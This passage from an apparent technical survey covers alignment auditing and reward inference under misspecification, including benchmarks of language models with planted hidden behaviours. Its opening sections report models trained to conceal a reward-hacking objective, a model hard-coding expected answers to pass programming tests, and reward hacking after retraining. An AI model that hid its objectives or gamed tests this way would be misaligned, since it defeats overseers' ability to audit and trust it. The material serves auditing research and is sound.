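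### Descriptions of language models with planted behaviours

Alignment auditing studies test whether investigators can describe a hidden behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a language model. In a study by Marks and colleagues (2025), the hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, and the model was also trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated without knowing the objective and three identified it.

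People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses a language-model agent as the investigator. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questions a model, then writes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess matches the true description. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

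With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many text openings and has the model continue them outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on the models' training, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

In some of the failures, the agent didn't come up with the right description. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but mistook the behavior for sycophancy. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool for reading its internal activations picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

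The scoring rules differ between studies. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the auditor gives one description of a sentence or two, or reports no hidden behaviour, and is told to commit to an answer even when the evidence is weak. An auditor allowed ten guesses has more chances to be right by luck, while a single forced guess can make a weak hunch look like a finding.

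The description treated as true can be unreliable too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 passed. As with CoinRun agents trained to reach a coin, a model may not do what researchers trained it to do.

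These auditing studies interpret behaviour directly and don't train a new model on each hypothesis. They can score a guess because they already know the right answer, which an analyst with an unknown policy doesn't. AuditBench's method for planting behaviours could help, because it starts from a description, generates thousands of example conversations or documents about the behaviour, and fine-tunes a model on them. An analyst could do this for each of an auditor's ten guesses and compare the resulting models with the unknown policy. Because this would turn each guess into training data instead of a reward, it would test what the model does more than how reinforcement learning produced it.

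### Vague sentences

A vague sentence is hard to refute because it fits many rewards. Suppose the analyst tests "special objects are good" on the four-object policy, and each time the language model translates the sentence into a reward, it picks one of the four objects at random to be special. A quarter of the agents trained on these rewards will match the policy. If every agent trained on "the red cross is good" matches it and the two sentences start out equally likely, the posterior is 0.2 for the vague sentence and 0.8 for the precise one. Averaging over translations therefore penalises vagueness. The penalty disappears if the analyst keeps only the best translation of each sentence, because both then produce agents that match the policy perfectly, and each sentence gets 0.5.

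The penalty also doesn't help when the precise sentence is missing. If the other candidates are "red is good" and "crosses are good", neither will match, and the vague sentence will get almost all the probability. It would also get almost all the probability for a policy that favoured any other single object. The translation that matched contains the useful information, so the analyst should report that reward along with the sentence. Auditors' descriptions can also be too vague. "It tries to please users" could fit the AuditBench models that flatter users, agree with their mistakes or try to form emotional bonds with them.

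### Paraphrases

Several sentences can describe the same goal and split its probability. Suppose "picks the red cross", "prefers crosses that are red" and two similar sentences each have a posterior probability of 0.15, and "red is good" has 0.4. The goal of picking the red cross has a total probability of 0.6, but "red is good" is the highest-ranked sentence. Paraphrases can also inflate a goal's prior, as rescaled copies of a reward would.

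The analyst should therefore group sentences that describe the same goal before assigning the prior, then add up the probability within each group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues only had to merge identical guesses, because each word has one spelling. For sentences, comparing the rewards is safer than comparing the wording. Comparing the agents' behaviour also works, as long as the tests distinguish the goals.

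### A scorer with a different reading

The language model may also write code that doesn't match what the analyst meant. For example, the analyst might write "red and cross-shaped objects are good" to mean objects that have both properties, but the code adds a reward for each property.

| Object | Value the analyst means | Value in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2.94 | 5.88 |
| Red ring | 0 | 2.94 |
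| Blue cross | 0 | 2.94 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 |

Under the logistic rule, an agent trained on this code picks the red ring over the blue ring 95% of the time. The observed policy does so half the time, so the analyst rejects a sentence that was right in the intended sense. Conversely, if the code for "red is good" rewards only the red cross, the agent will match the policy, and readers of the report will wrongly expect the policy to favour red rings. The analyst can catch either mistake before training by printing the code's value for each of the four objects.

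A language model that scores behaviour directly is harder to check, because it may interpret its instructions differently from case to case. Those instructions can also be broader than the analyst intends. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a judge that looks for planted behaviours in a model's responses is told to count paraphrases and indirect references as matches. If the behaviour were "recommends Italian food", a response that mentioned pasta only to advise against it might count. If such a judge supplied the reward, training could produce an agent that exploits these loose criteria.

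### The limits of an unlimited language

English can describe far more goals than any list of features, but inference can only return a sentence that someone or something has proposed. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' scenarios, the true word was "chump", and the first moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the algorithm with N = 2 didn't propose it until then either. The method that considered every word gave it a substantial probability two moves earlier. "Chump" was in the hypothesis space throughout, but the proposer rarely generated it.

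If a proposer suggests the true goal with probability q on each draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. With q = 0.001, 100 draws miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of including it. The weights can't correct for this, because only goals that have been drawn get a weight. But drawing sentences takes little computation, and duplicates don't need new training runs, so it is worth drawing many.

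Better evidence can make the right proposal more likely. In tests on one version of an AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a tool that showed features related to AI governance. Examples also guide a proposer, but they can narrow its search. Davidson and colleagues generated new games, and 100 people rated both these and real games. The ratings did not differ significantly between real games and generated games of similar types, but the raters found generated games of types that no participant had invented less human-like and harder to understand.

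The reward code also can't always express "pick the colour you didn't pick last time", which is on the analyst's list. Sapora and colleagues' reward functions take only the current state as input, so they can't reward alternating colours unless the state records the previous choice. Wang and colleagues' code can store information during an episode but loses it when the episode ends, so it can't reward alternation if each choice is a separate episode.

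## Reading the posterior when no candidate is right

The policy's goal may not be among the candidates, however the analyst writes them. The inference still returns a posterior, which usually becomes more concentrated with more data.

### Only relative fit counts

The posterior formula for a finite list divides by a sum over the candidates on that list. If every likelihood were a million times smaller, the sum would shrink by the same factor and the posterior would stay the same. A candidate can therefore get a high posterior probability by fitting the policy better than the others on the list, even if it fits poorly. If the list has only one candidate, its posterior probability is 1 whatever the policy does.

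The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate's predictions $P_\theta$ are from the policy's actual behaviour $P_*$:

$$D(P_* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P_*(x)\,\ln\frac{P_*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

Each new observation changes the log-odds between two candidates by, on average, the difference between their divergences. The log-odds in favor of the candidate with the smallest divergence therefore grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data, even if that divergence is large.

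Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. Kelly and colleagues describe these as the values with the smallest divergence from the true process. They are called pseudo-true, so a pseudo-true candidate is a wrong one that is still the closest on the list.

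In the four-object example, "red is good" is wrong about three pairs. It predicts that the policy will pick the red cross over the red ring 50% of the time, but the real figure is 95%, which adds 0.49 to its divergence. It also predicts that the policy will pick the red ring over each blue object 95% of the time, but the real figure is 50%, which adds 0.83 for each of the two pairs. The total is 2.16 for one choice from each of the six pairs. "Crosses are good" has the same total by symmetry.

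The analyst might add a third candidate that values all four objects equally. It predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong only for the three pairs with the red cross, so its divergence is 3 × 0.49 ≈ 1.48. This is the lowest of the three, which makes it the pseudo-true candidate. With even priors and 100 choices from each pair, it would get more than 99% of the posterior probability in about 99% of audits. The analyst would then conclude that the policy has no preferences, although it picks the red cross 95% of the time when it is offered.

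This happens because the divergence heavily penalises confident mistakes. "Red is good" assigns only 5% probability to choices the policy makes half the time, which increases the divergence more than missing a strong preference altogether.

### Two equally wrong candidates

Suppose the list contains only "red is good" and "crosses are good", with even priors. Although the two fit equally badly, the posterior almost never stays near 50% for each.

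The likelihoods differ only through two counts. Let A be the number of times the policy picks a red object over a blue one, and B the number of times it picks a cross over a ring. Each pick of red over blue has a probability of 0.95 under "red is good", and each pick of blue over red has a probability of 0.05. The same numbers apply to crosses and rings under "crosses are good". Everything else cancels, and the posterior odds in favour of red are

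$$\frac{p(\text{red} \mid x)}{p(\text{crosses} \mid x)} = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{A-B} = 19^{A-B}$$

With 100 choices from each pair, A and B both average 290 out of 400. Suppose that in one audit A is 296 and B is 284. The odds in favour of red are then $19^{12}$, or about 2 quadrillion, to one. If a second audit of the same policy gave 284 for A and 296 for B, the odds would favour crosses just as strongly.

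A gap of 12 is normal. For one choice from each pair, A − B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.595, which gives the log-odds a variance of

$$(\ln 19)^2 \times 1.595 \approx 13.8$$

After 100 choices from each pair, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 37. More than 99% confidence in one candidate requires log-odds of only 4.6 in either direction, which means a difference of at least 2 between A and B. About 90% of audits reach this. Half of them favour red and half favour crosses, purely by chance.

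| Choices from each pair | Audits that report over 99% confidence in one wrong goal |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 90% |
| 10,000 | about 99% |

More data makes the problem worse because chance differences between A and B grow with the square root of the number of choices, while the difference needed for 99% confidence stays at 2. The favourite can also change as data accumulates. This fits Berk's result, which allows the final set to contain several values. Berk also gives an example where the posterior never settles on any distribution over them.

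Near-ties behave like exact ties for a long time, and the posterior becomes confident well before it reliably favors the less wrong candidate. Suppose the policy picks the red ring over the blue ring 52% of the time instead of 50%. "Red is good" is now slightly closer to the policy and will eventually win. But with 100 choices from each pair, about 39% of audits still end with more than 99% confidence in crosses. Reducing this to about 1% takes roughly 20,000 choices from each pair.

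If "the red cross is good" were on the list, it would easily beat both candidates, with log-odds over each averaging 216 after 100 choices from each pair. The data are informative enough to identify the right goal, so when the posterior is confident in a wrong one, the analyst has no reason to suspect the data.

The calculation assumes that all agents trained on the same candidate choose with the same probabilities. If these probabilities vary between training runs, the odds become less extreme, because that variation could explain part of the gap between 296 and 284.

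### What a credible interval covers

When the candidates are numerical weights, analysts often report a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is right and there is plenty of data, these intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage.

Suppose the analyst of the four-object policy uses a single feature, "red", with weight w. The logistic rule then predicts the same probability, σ(w), for all four pairs that differ in colour. The policy actually picks red 95% of the time in two of these pairs and 50% of the time in the other two. The pseudo-true weight matches the average, 72.5%:

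$$\sigma(w) = 0.725 \;\Rightarrow\; w \approx 0.97$$

With 100 choices from each pair and a broad prior, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.19. It excludes both 2.94 and 0, the only weights that match any of the four pairs. Further choices will narrow the interval around 0.97. (A space with weights for both features would have its own pseudo-true candidate, also wrong.)

One might still hope that the interval has the right coverage for the pseudo-true weight. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that in general it doesn't. With n observations, under their conditions, the posterior is approximately a bell curve whose variance is the left-hand expression below. The best estimate of the weight varies between repeated experiments with the variance on the right:

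$$\frac{1}{nV} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}$$

V is the curvature of the divergence at the pseudo-true weight, and J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there. The two expressions agree when the model is correct, because V and J are then equal. If V and J differ, as they can when the model is misspecified, the posterior has the wrong width.

A posterior interval can be too wide or too narrow. In the one-weight example, it is slightly too wide and contains 0.97 in about 98% of audits. It can be far too narrow in an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, where the model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 but the real variance is σ². If σ² is 10, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 46% of the time.

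An analyst could make the same mistake by treating dependent choices as independent. If a policy makes each choice ten times in a row, 100 recorded choices contain only as much information as 10 independent ones. The estimate's variance is then ten times what the model assumes, as in the example with σ² = 10.

*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives a similar result for models with several levels of randomness, where credible sets can again be too narrow or too wide. Goal inference has this structure because a reward can lead to different policies, and each policy can lead to different behaviour.

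Wider intervals wouldn't solve the main problem, because even a method with perfect coverage would reliably find 0.97, which is the wrong description of the policy.

### How approximate Bayesian computation chooses

ABC doesn't use the likelihood, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't determine its pseudo-true candidate. Kelly and colleagues report that under misspecification, the ABC posterior gathers on the candidate whose expected summary statistics are closest to the observed ones. If $b(\theta)$ is the average value of the statistics for agents trained on θ, $b_*$ is the average for the observed policy, and d is the chosen distance, the pseudo-true candidate is

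$$\theta_* = \arg\min_\theta\, d\big(b_*,\, b(\theta)\big)$$

It therefore depends on which statistics the analyst chooses and how the analyst measures distance. The table compares three measures for the four-object policy.

| Measure of misfit | "Red is good" | "Crosses are good" | All objects equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, one choice per pair | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| Sum of the gaps in all six choice frequencies | 135 points | 135 points | 135 points |
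| Gap in how often the policy picks an available red cross | 15 points | 15 points | 45 points |

The first measure favours the conclusion that the policy has no preferences, the second can't separate the three candidates, and the third rules out that conclusion. Reporting only the winning candidate hides the choice of measure, so the analyst should also report the statistics and the distance.

If the smallest achievable distance is zero, the statistics are compatible with the hypothesis space, even if the full behaviour isn't. For example, suppose the only statistic is how often the policy picks the red cross over the blue ring, and the observed rate is 95%. "Red is good" and "crosses are good" both predict exactly that rate, so ABC would accept agents trained on either.

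The tolerance can also hide poor fit. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski take a mean μ(θ) and a standard deviation s(θ) for each candidate's discrepancy from their Gaussian process, and approximate the likelihood by the probability that the discrepancy falls within the tolerance ε:

$$\tilde L(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \mu(\theta)}{s(\theta)}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \min_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')$$

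Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set ε to the lowest predicted discrepancy because it is the "best that the model can do" with the available information. At the best candidate, μ(θ) equals ε, so the approximate likelihood is Φ(0) = 0.5, however badly that candidate fits.

If every candidate's prediction errors became ten times as large, every predicted value would rise by ln 10, because the discrepancy is logarithmic. The tolerance would rise by the same amount, so the posterior wouldn't change.

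The rule for setting the tolerance ε makes sense when the true goal is among the candidates. Even the right candidate then has some discrepancy, because training runs and trips vary, and a much stricter tolerance would reject almost everything. When the true goal is missing, the same rule treats the misfit as ordinary variation. Reporting ε alongside the posterior would at least preserve information about the size of the misfit.

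ABC can still be less overconfident than the exact calculation for two candidates. Suppose the red ring wins 53 of 100 choices against each blue object, the blue cross wins 47 of 100 against the blue ring, and the red cross wins 95 of 100 against each other object. This gives A = 296 and B = 284, as before. The Euclidean distance between the observed and predicted frequencies is 0.746 for "red is good" and 0.815 for "crosses are good".

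If the distance varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the tolerance rule gives approximate likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.083. The posterior probability of red is then about 86%, compared with near certainty in the exact calculation. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the probability is more than 99.9%. In both cases, the best candidate predicts three of the six frequencies wrongly, by more than 40 percentage points each.

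Kelly and colleagues also warn that ABC intervals generally lack valid coverage under misspecification and that the posterior need not approach a bell curve. Some analysts use regression to adjust accepted parameter values for imperfect matches, but this can move the posterior away from the pseudo-true value.

### Neural posterior estimation on unfamiliar behaviour

A neural posterior estimator learns to give accurate posteriors for the behaviour of simulated agents, but no simulated agent behaves like a policy whose goal lies outside the space. Two networks with the same training loss could therefore return different posteriors for the observed policy. Testing them on more simulated agents wouldn't reveal this because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, good performance on simulations doesn't show how a network will perform on data that the simulator can't produce.

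*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect outside goal inference. One experiment uses a standard psychological model of reaction times, in which evidence accumulates until a person chooses one of two options. A neural network infers the model's five parameters from a set of reaction times. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the observations with responses the model doesn't allow for: fast guesses, slow responses from mind wandering, or a combination of the two.

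They could calculate this model's likelihood, so they compared the network's posterior with a reference posterior from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method. The table gives the median distance between the two posteriors over 100 data sets. They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples and is zero for identical distributions.

| Data | Median distance from the reference posterior |
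|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast and slow combined | 1.90 |

The reference posterior uses the same wrong model, so it also concentrates on a pseudo-true value. The distances in the table measure error beyond what the wrong model causes. This additional error depends strongly on the kind of contamination. With slow responses, its interval (0.23 to 1.01) overlaps the interval for uncontaminated data (0.13 to 0.56), but with fast guesses the interval starts at 1.44.

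In another experiment, closer to the problem of a missing goal, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer 20 style parameters from images of the digits 0 to 4, then gave it images of 5 to 9. The typical error in the parameters was 0.109 for the familiar digits and between 0.745 and 0.993 for the new ones. Telling the network which digit each image showed didn't solve this, with errors of 0.124 for familiar digits and 0.693 to 1.223 for new ones. The network still returned a full posterior for each image.

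Inference can also fail when a candidate is in the space but too rare in the simulations. In a simpler experiment with a known exact posterior, Schmitt and colleagues found that data from parameter values that were unlikely under the training prior also increased the error. An analyst who draws 1,000 candidates mostly from simple goals can get the same kind of failure when the true goal is unusual, even if the prior allows it.

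The same experiment shows a trade-off in choosing summary statistics. Two learned statistics were enough to infer the two means in the task. With only two, the network's posterior was fairly accurate even when the data had the wrong amount of noise, but the statistics didn't reveal the misfit. With four, the misfit became visible, but the posterior error grew. Extra statistics let the network respond to features of the data that the candidates can't explain.

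Kelly and colleagues compare several methods on one misspecified problem. The model describes a time series with a single parameter θ, which controls the correlation between neighbouring values. The real data come from a process with no such correlation but with changing volatility. The two summary statistics are the variance and the covariance between neighbouring values. No value of θ matches both, but θ = 0 is the closest by ordinary distance.

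The posteriors from ABC and neural posterior estimation both concentrated around zero. Synthetic likelihood, which assumes the statistics are normally distributed, gave a posterior with several peaks away from zero. It measures misfit relative to how much the simulated statistics vary, so a candidate with highly variable simulations can appear to fit better. Training a network to estimate the likelihood instead of the posterior gave a posterior concentrated at the edge of the allowed range. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the behavior of the neural methods is hard to predict. Theorists have worked out what ABC converges to under misspecification, but there is no comparable result for neural estimators.

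### Contraction in the Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that an audit is resolving ambiguity about a language model's objective. They approximate the posterior for their linear reward with an independent bell curve for each weight and measure its spread by the log-determinant of the covariance, which in this case is the sum of the logarithms of the variances:

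$$\log\det\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln \sigma_i^2$$

They split the paired responses into five equal rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model tuned to avoid toxic text, the log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. They describe this as a dramatic reduction in the set of possible rewards.

The drop is less dramatic per weight. If the reward has one weight for each of the model's 2,048 embedding dimensions, a fall of 701 in the sum means that a weight's standard deviation fell by about 16% on average.

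The comparison also doesn't establish that updating in rounds was responsible. Each of the five rounds had 3,000 optimisation steps, so the sequential run had 15,000 in total. The appendix doesn't specify whether the single-round run used all the data or only a fifth of it. If it used a fifth, the sequential posterior should be narrower simply because it saw more data. If it used all the data, exact Bayesian updating would give the same result either way:

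$$p(\theta \mid D_1, \ldots, D_5) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{5} p(D_k \mid \theta)$$

A difference would then come from the approximation or the optimisation, not from better evidence about the objective.

Predictive performance changed much less than the log-determinant. Pairwise accuracy was 75.97% with one round and 75.24% with five. For single texts, the probability that the reward ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one rose from 0.795 to 0.832.

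A posterior can contract even when none of the candidates is good. In the one-weight example, the standard deviation falls from 0.11 to 0.011 as the data increase from 100 to 10,000 choices per pair, yet no weight fits the policy. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expanding posterior would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. That check may catch some problems, but it misses this one because the posterior contracts steadily.

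Their own results show that a narrow posterior does not guarantee a good fit. With Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the final log-determinant was −1285 for toxicity and −1184 for helpfulness, while the ranking scores for single texts were 0.916 for toxicity and 0.70 for helpfulness. The posterior was almost as narrow for helpfulness, although the reward was much less accurate.

Approximating the weights as independent can also create contraction where the data leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose "red" and "cross" always occur together, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the choices measure the sum of the weights with a standard error of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the two are negatively correlated. The independent approximation that minimises the divergence used in Bou and colleagues' method gives each weight a standard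 deviation of only 0.1, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that both weights are known precisely.

The centre of such an approximation is less of a problem with plenty of data. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that approximate posteriors of this general kind centre on the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. An approximation can therefore find the pseudo-true reward and still misstate the uncertainty around it.

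### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and retraining

In addition to contraction, Bou and colleagues check that the reward's predictions are well calibrated, meaning that preferences predicted with 80% probability hold about 80% of the time. The average calibration error for pairs was 0.0425 with five rounds.

Calibration is useful, but a candidate can be calibrated and still be the wrong goal. In the one-weight example, the pseudo-true candidate predicts that the policy will pick red over blue 72.5% of the time. The policy does pick red at that rate on average across the four red-blue pairs, so the candidate is perfectly calibrated on these choices, even though its prediction is wrong for every individual pair.

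The reported pairwise accuracy and Brier score also can't both come from the same predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. If the reward ranks 24.76% of pairs wrongly, each of those pairs has a squared difference of at least 0.25, so the score must be at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.0528. Bou and colleagues rescale some probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the difference.

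Their second check is whether the posterior can be used to detect inputs where the reward is unreliable. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected responses from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and a toxicity classifier scored about 0.55 to 0.58. Better detection is an advantage of keeping a posterior instead of a single reward.

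They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and an input's distance from the training data. For a linear reward, much of this is built in. The variance of the reward for a response with embedding φ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi$$

This variance grows as φ moves away from zero, and Bou and colleagues standardise the embeddings so that zero is the average of the training data. An unusual input therefore gets a high variance whether or not the space contains the objective. A familiar input can get a low variance even if the reward is wrong about it, as the one-weight candidate is wrong about red rings and blue rings.

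Their strongest evidence comes from retraining. They fine-tuned the original model on the average reward from each round and compared the results with fine-tuning on the true toxicity reward. Rewards from the second round onwards produced reductions in toxicity and training curves similar to those from the true reward. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, with outputs such as "Edit. And". Checking preference accuracy alone could miss this problem.

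This is good evidence that the linear space contains a usable substitute for the toxicity reward, but weaker evidence about everything else the tuned model may have learned. If tuning had also made the model avoid a harmless topic, a reward for low toxicity could still reproduce the toxicity results and training curves. Detecting the difference would require comparing how often each model avoids that topic. The experiment also doesn't test whether other rewards with high posterior probability would lead to the same behaviour, because Bou and colleagues retrained on the average reward from each posterior.

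## Judging how wrong a near-miss goal is

A near-miss attribution is a reported goal that matches the policy's behavior in most tested situations but differs from its real goal. Such a substitute reward can be good enough for one purpose but misleading for another, so the analyst needs a way to judge how far it is from the real goal.

### The best linear fit

Suppose the analyst of the four-object policy gives "red" and "cross" one weight each and tests all six pairs equally often. The policy treats colour and shape alike, so the two best weights are equal. The most likely weight w also has to predict the right total number of red choices. In one round of the four pairs that put red against blue, the policy picks red 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.9 times on average, so

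$$2\,\sigma(w) + \sigma(2w) + 0.5 = 2.9 \;\Rightarrow\; w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

| Pair | Policy picks the first object | Linear fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross, red ring | 95% | 75% |
| Red cross, blue cross | 95% | 75% |
| Red cross, blue ring | 95% | 90% |
| Red ring, blue cross | 50% | 50% |
| Red ring, blue ring | 50% | 75% |
| Blue cross, blue ring | 50% | 75% |

The standard error of each weight is about 0.12 with 100 choices per pair and 0.012 with 10,000, by the usual formula, which assumes a correct model. The weights vary slightly less than this between audits. With 10,000 choices per pair, the 95% interval for each weight runs from about 1.07 to 1.12.

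An analyst with these results would probably report that the policy prefers red things and crosses about equally strongly. That report would be wrong. It predicts that the policy will choose a red ring over a blue ring 75% of the time, when the policy is indifferent between them, and it understates the one preference the policy has. The overall rates don't reveal the mistake, because the fit predicts 290 red choices out of 400, which exactly matches the policy's average.

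### Why the wrong features get the credit

Red gets a positive weight because it often accompanies the missing feature, red × cross, even though the policy has no preference for red itself. In two of the four pairs that put red against blue, the red object is the red cross, which is the policy's target.

The effect is easiest to calculate if the analyst fits the log-odds by least squares. Let X contain the differences in "red" and "cross" for each pair, z the differences in the missing feature, w the true weights of the two included features, and $w_z$ the true weight of the missing one. The fitted weights are then

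$$\hat w = w + (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}z\; w_z$$

Here w is zero for both features and $w_z$ is 2.94. The factor in front of $w_z$ is 0.5 for each feature, so each gets half the missing weight, or 1.47. The likelihood fit gives 1.10 instead because it matches choice probabilities, not log-odds.

A feature that varies independently of the missing one picks up none of its weight. If the analyst randomises which object appears on the left, "left" will get a weight of about zero. The features that pick up the most weight are those that occur with the missing feature in the tests, and a reader would also find these the most believable. In CoinRun, the wall could pick up the weight that belongs to "move right".

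### A different audit, a different near miss

The weights depend on which features occur together in the tests, so the analyst can change which candidate is closest by changing the tests, even if the policy stays the same. A linear reward always predicts the same preference for red over blue among crosses as among rings, so the last column of the table applies to both shapes. The true figures are 95% for crosses and 50% for rings.

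| Audit | Closest weights for red and cross | Predicted preference for red |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 1.10 and 1.10 | 75% |
| Pairs with the red cross ten times as often as the others | 1.99 and 1.99 | 88% |
| Pairs with the red cross a tenth as often as the others | 0.28 and 0.28 | 57% |
| No test of the red ring against the blue ring | 1.69 and 1.26 | 84% |
| One summary statistic: how often the policy picks an available red cross | 2.56 and 2.56, if equal | 93% |
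| Prior that allows only weights of 0 and 2.94 | 0 and 0 | 50% |

Leaving out the two rings makes the policy appear to weight colour more heavily than shape. The difference between the weights comes entirely from the missing test, but it is about 2.5 standard errors with 100 choices per pair and 25 with 10,000, so the analyst could easily publish it as a finding.

Many pairs of weights match the single summary statistic perfectly, including some that put nearly all the weight on one feature, so the choice among them depends on the prior.

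The restrictive prior in the last row allows only four candidates: "red is good", "crosses are good", both together and neither. "Neither" comes closest, as "all objects equal" did earlier. A prior that only makes some weights less likely does less damage. For example, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the weights from 1.10 to about 0.68 with 10 choices per pair, but has almost no effect with 10,000.

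An analyst who reports a near miss should therefore report the mix of tests and the prior along with the statistics and the distance. It is also worth repeating the fit under a few different mixes, which needs no new data because it only changes how much each pair counts. If the true goal were in the space, the fitted weights would stay about the same across mixes, but here they range from 0.28 to 1.99.

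### Measuring the distance between rewards

All these fits minimise a distance in behaviour on the tests, but the analyst may also want to know how different the rewards themselves are. The straight-line distance between two lists of values is a poor measure of this. The linear fit gives the four objects values of 2.20, 1.10, 1.10 and 0, which is a distance of 1.72 from the true values of 2.94, 0, 0 and 0. Doubling the true values gives a larger distance, 2.94, even though the goal is the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the distance can also be tiny between two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, if both rewards are close to zero.

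Their solution is to standardise the rewards before comparing them. One way to do so starts with any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. If $V^\pi(s)$ is that policy's expected future reward from state s, the standardised reward is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

This removes differences that come only from potential-based shaping or from averaging over an action's outcomes. Dividing by the length of the result removes differences in scale, and the distance is half of what remains:

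$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(R_1)}{\|c(R_1)\|} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\|c(R_2)\|} \right\|$$

If c(R) is zero everywhere, it is left at zero to avoid dividing by zero. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards, whose standardised forms are at right angles, are about 0.71 apart. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 from any other goal.

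The distance depends on the environment because both the outcomes and $V^\pi$ do. An older measure, EPIC, does not depend on the environment. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that EPIC can put two rewards almost 1 apart even if they are equivalent in the environment in question. For example, a reward for winning a lottery and a suitable reward for buying a ticket would be equivalent but far apart under EPIC.

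### From reward distance to regret

The third kind of closeness concerns consequences. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the real goal R, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that is optimal for the reported goal. The normalised regret is the share of the possible return that $\hat\pi$ loses:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)}$$

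The linear fit has no regret on the six test pairs. An agent that is optimal for it always takes the red cross when it can, and its choices in the other pairs don't affect how well it does on the real goal.

Training doesn't always reach the optimum, so it also makes sense to check how bad a policy can be while still scoring well under the reported goal. Suppose one policy always takes the red cross, and takes the blue ring over the red ring and the blue cross. A second policy gives up the red cross whenever the alternative is the red ring or the blue cross, and takes both of those over the blue ring. The linear fit scores the two policies equally, but under the real goal the second loses two thirds of the possible return.

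Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance limits this kind of loss. If the reported goal $\hat R$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant U that depends on the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so two rewards that are far apart always disagree seriously about some pair of policies.

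| Reported goal | Divergence from observed behaviour | Reward distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit | 0.59 | 0.30 | 67% |
| "Red is good" | 2.16 | 0.46 | 100% |
| "Crosses are good" | 2.16 | 0.46 | 100% |
| All objects equal | 1.48 | 0.50 | 100% |

The linear fit is closest to the real goal by every measure. "All objects equal" is second closest in behaviour but last in reward distance. Inference that minimises divergence will therefore rank it above "red is good", even though "red is good" is closer to the real goal in reward distance.

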